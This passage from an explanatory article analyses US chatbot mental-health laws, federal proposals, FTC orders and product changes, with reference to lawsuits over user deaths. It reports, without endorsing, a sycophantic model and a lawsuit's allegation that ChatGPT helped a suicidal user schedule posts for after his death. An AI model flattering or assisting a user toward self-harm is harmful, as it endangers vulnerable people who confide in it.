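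The laws treat chatbots that an organization supplies less consistently. Utah's law exempts chatbots that provide only scripted output, so it would probably have exempted the original Tessa but covered the generative version. But Tessa already told people it was AI-powered, and the law doesn't require a company to disclose that its chatbot has started composing its own answers. Illinois's law allows self-help, and NEDA could have argued that Tessa offered this rather than therapy. Koko would probably have fallen outside all six laws, because Illinois exempts peer support and the other laws concern conversations with a chatbot, while Koko's users were writing to people who had a chatbot's help.

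General-purpose assistants are the hardest to classify. SB 243's definition seems broad enough to include ChatGPT, which can clearly meet some people's social needs, but New York's law excludes systems designed mainly for tasks such as research or technical help. Nevada's ban on systems "specifically programmed" for mental health care wouldn't cover an assistant built for general use. Sophie Rottenberg's own prompt made ChatGPT call itself her therapist, so OpenAI could say that it had neither made the claim nor offered her therapy. ChatGPT became "something resembling" a therapist for Alice Carrier though neither of them called it one, so there may have been no claim for a law to forbid.

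The laws on therapy would also have done little to help Bowen Wan or Mathias Habib, since neither went to ChatGPT for therapy. A suicide protocol could have applied to Mathias's later messages, but he lived in Lebanon, where the laws requiring one did not apply.

Illinois's approach has a drawback that the others mostly avoid. It stops companies from offering a chatbot like Therabot as therapy, even with good trial results and clinicians monitoring it, unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. People in Illinois can still confide in ChatGPT, which involves no therapist and isn't advertised as one. The law protects people from false promises of treatment, but it may steer some of them toward products not designed for therapy.

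### What 2026 added

Both California laws took effect in January 2026. Washington and Oregon then passed similar companion-chatbot laws that combine notices, suicide protocols and extra protections for minors. Tennessee followed Nevada in barring companies from presenting an AI as a qualified mental-health professional.

In Congress, the GUARD Act would combine the two approaches. The version senators introduced in October 2025 would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. It would also bar chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals and require them to state that they don't provide medical or psychological services, which the state notice laws don't require.

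Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposed federal law that would override many of them. Under the order, the proposal should leave state protections for children in place, but there is no similar exception for laws that protect adults who confide in chatbots.

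The Federal Trade Commission has been gathering evidence since September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The companies include Character Technologies, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The commission asked how they make money from keeping people engaged and what they disclose to users and parents about the chatbots' abilities and risks. The orders are part of an industry study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. But they could produce data that outside researchers have lacked, such as how often users see a notice and what they do next.

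### Changes to the products

Character Technologies made the most drastic change. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and it did so by November 25. Teenagers could still use more structured features, such as interactive stories. The company also added checks to estimate users' ages.

This rule would have kept Setzer, Juliana and J.F. from the conversations at issue in their cases if it had existed in 2023 and the company had identified their ages correctly. Unlike a disclaimer, it relies on age checks rather than on what a teenager believes about a character. However, the states opposing the sale of the company's data doubt its age records. Adults could also still reach supposed professionals after the change, and Pennsylvania's investigator found one, Emilie, months later.

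OpenAI's biggest change was to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It had tried to replace the model in August 2025, but restored it for paying users after many complained. When OpenAI announced the final removal, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people, and they were probably more attached to the model than most users were.

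Withdrawing a sycophantic model protects people whether or not they read notices, but its replacements can have the same problems. On March 30, more than six weeks after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should end his life. His family's lawsuit alleges that on the day he died, he told ChatGPT he wanted to schedule posts to appear after his death, and it helped him. If so, OpenAI removed the model that most of the lawsuits blame without fully fixing the failure they describe.

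Since September 2025, OpenAI has also let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and receive an alert if its reviewers see signs of acute distress. This comes closer than any notice to what a user might expect from a caregiver, but it works only if a parent has linked the accounts. Adam Raine's parents thought he was using ChatGPT for schoolwork, so they would have had little reason to link their accounts to his.

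In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version built specifically to protect teenagers, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sexual conversations. In October, the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of these protections don't work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe product.

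Measures for teenagers also do not cover many of the people in the lawsuits. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, five of the eight cases in the original petition against OpenAI concern deaths. Two of the people who died, Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, were teenagers, but the other three were 23, 26 and 48.
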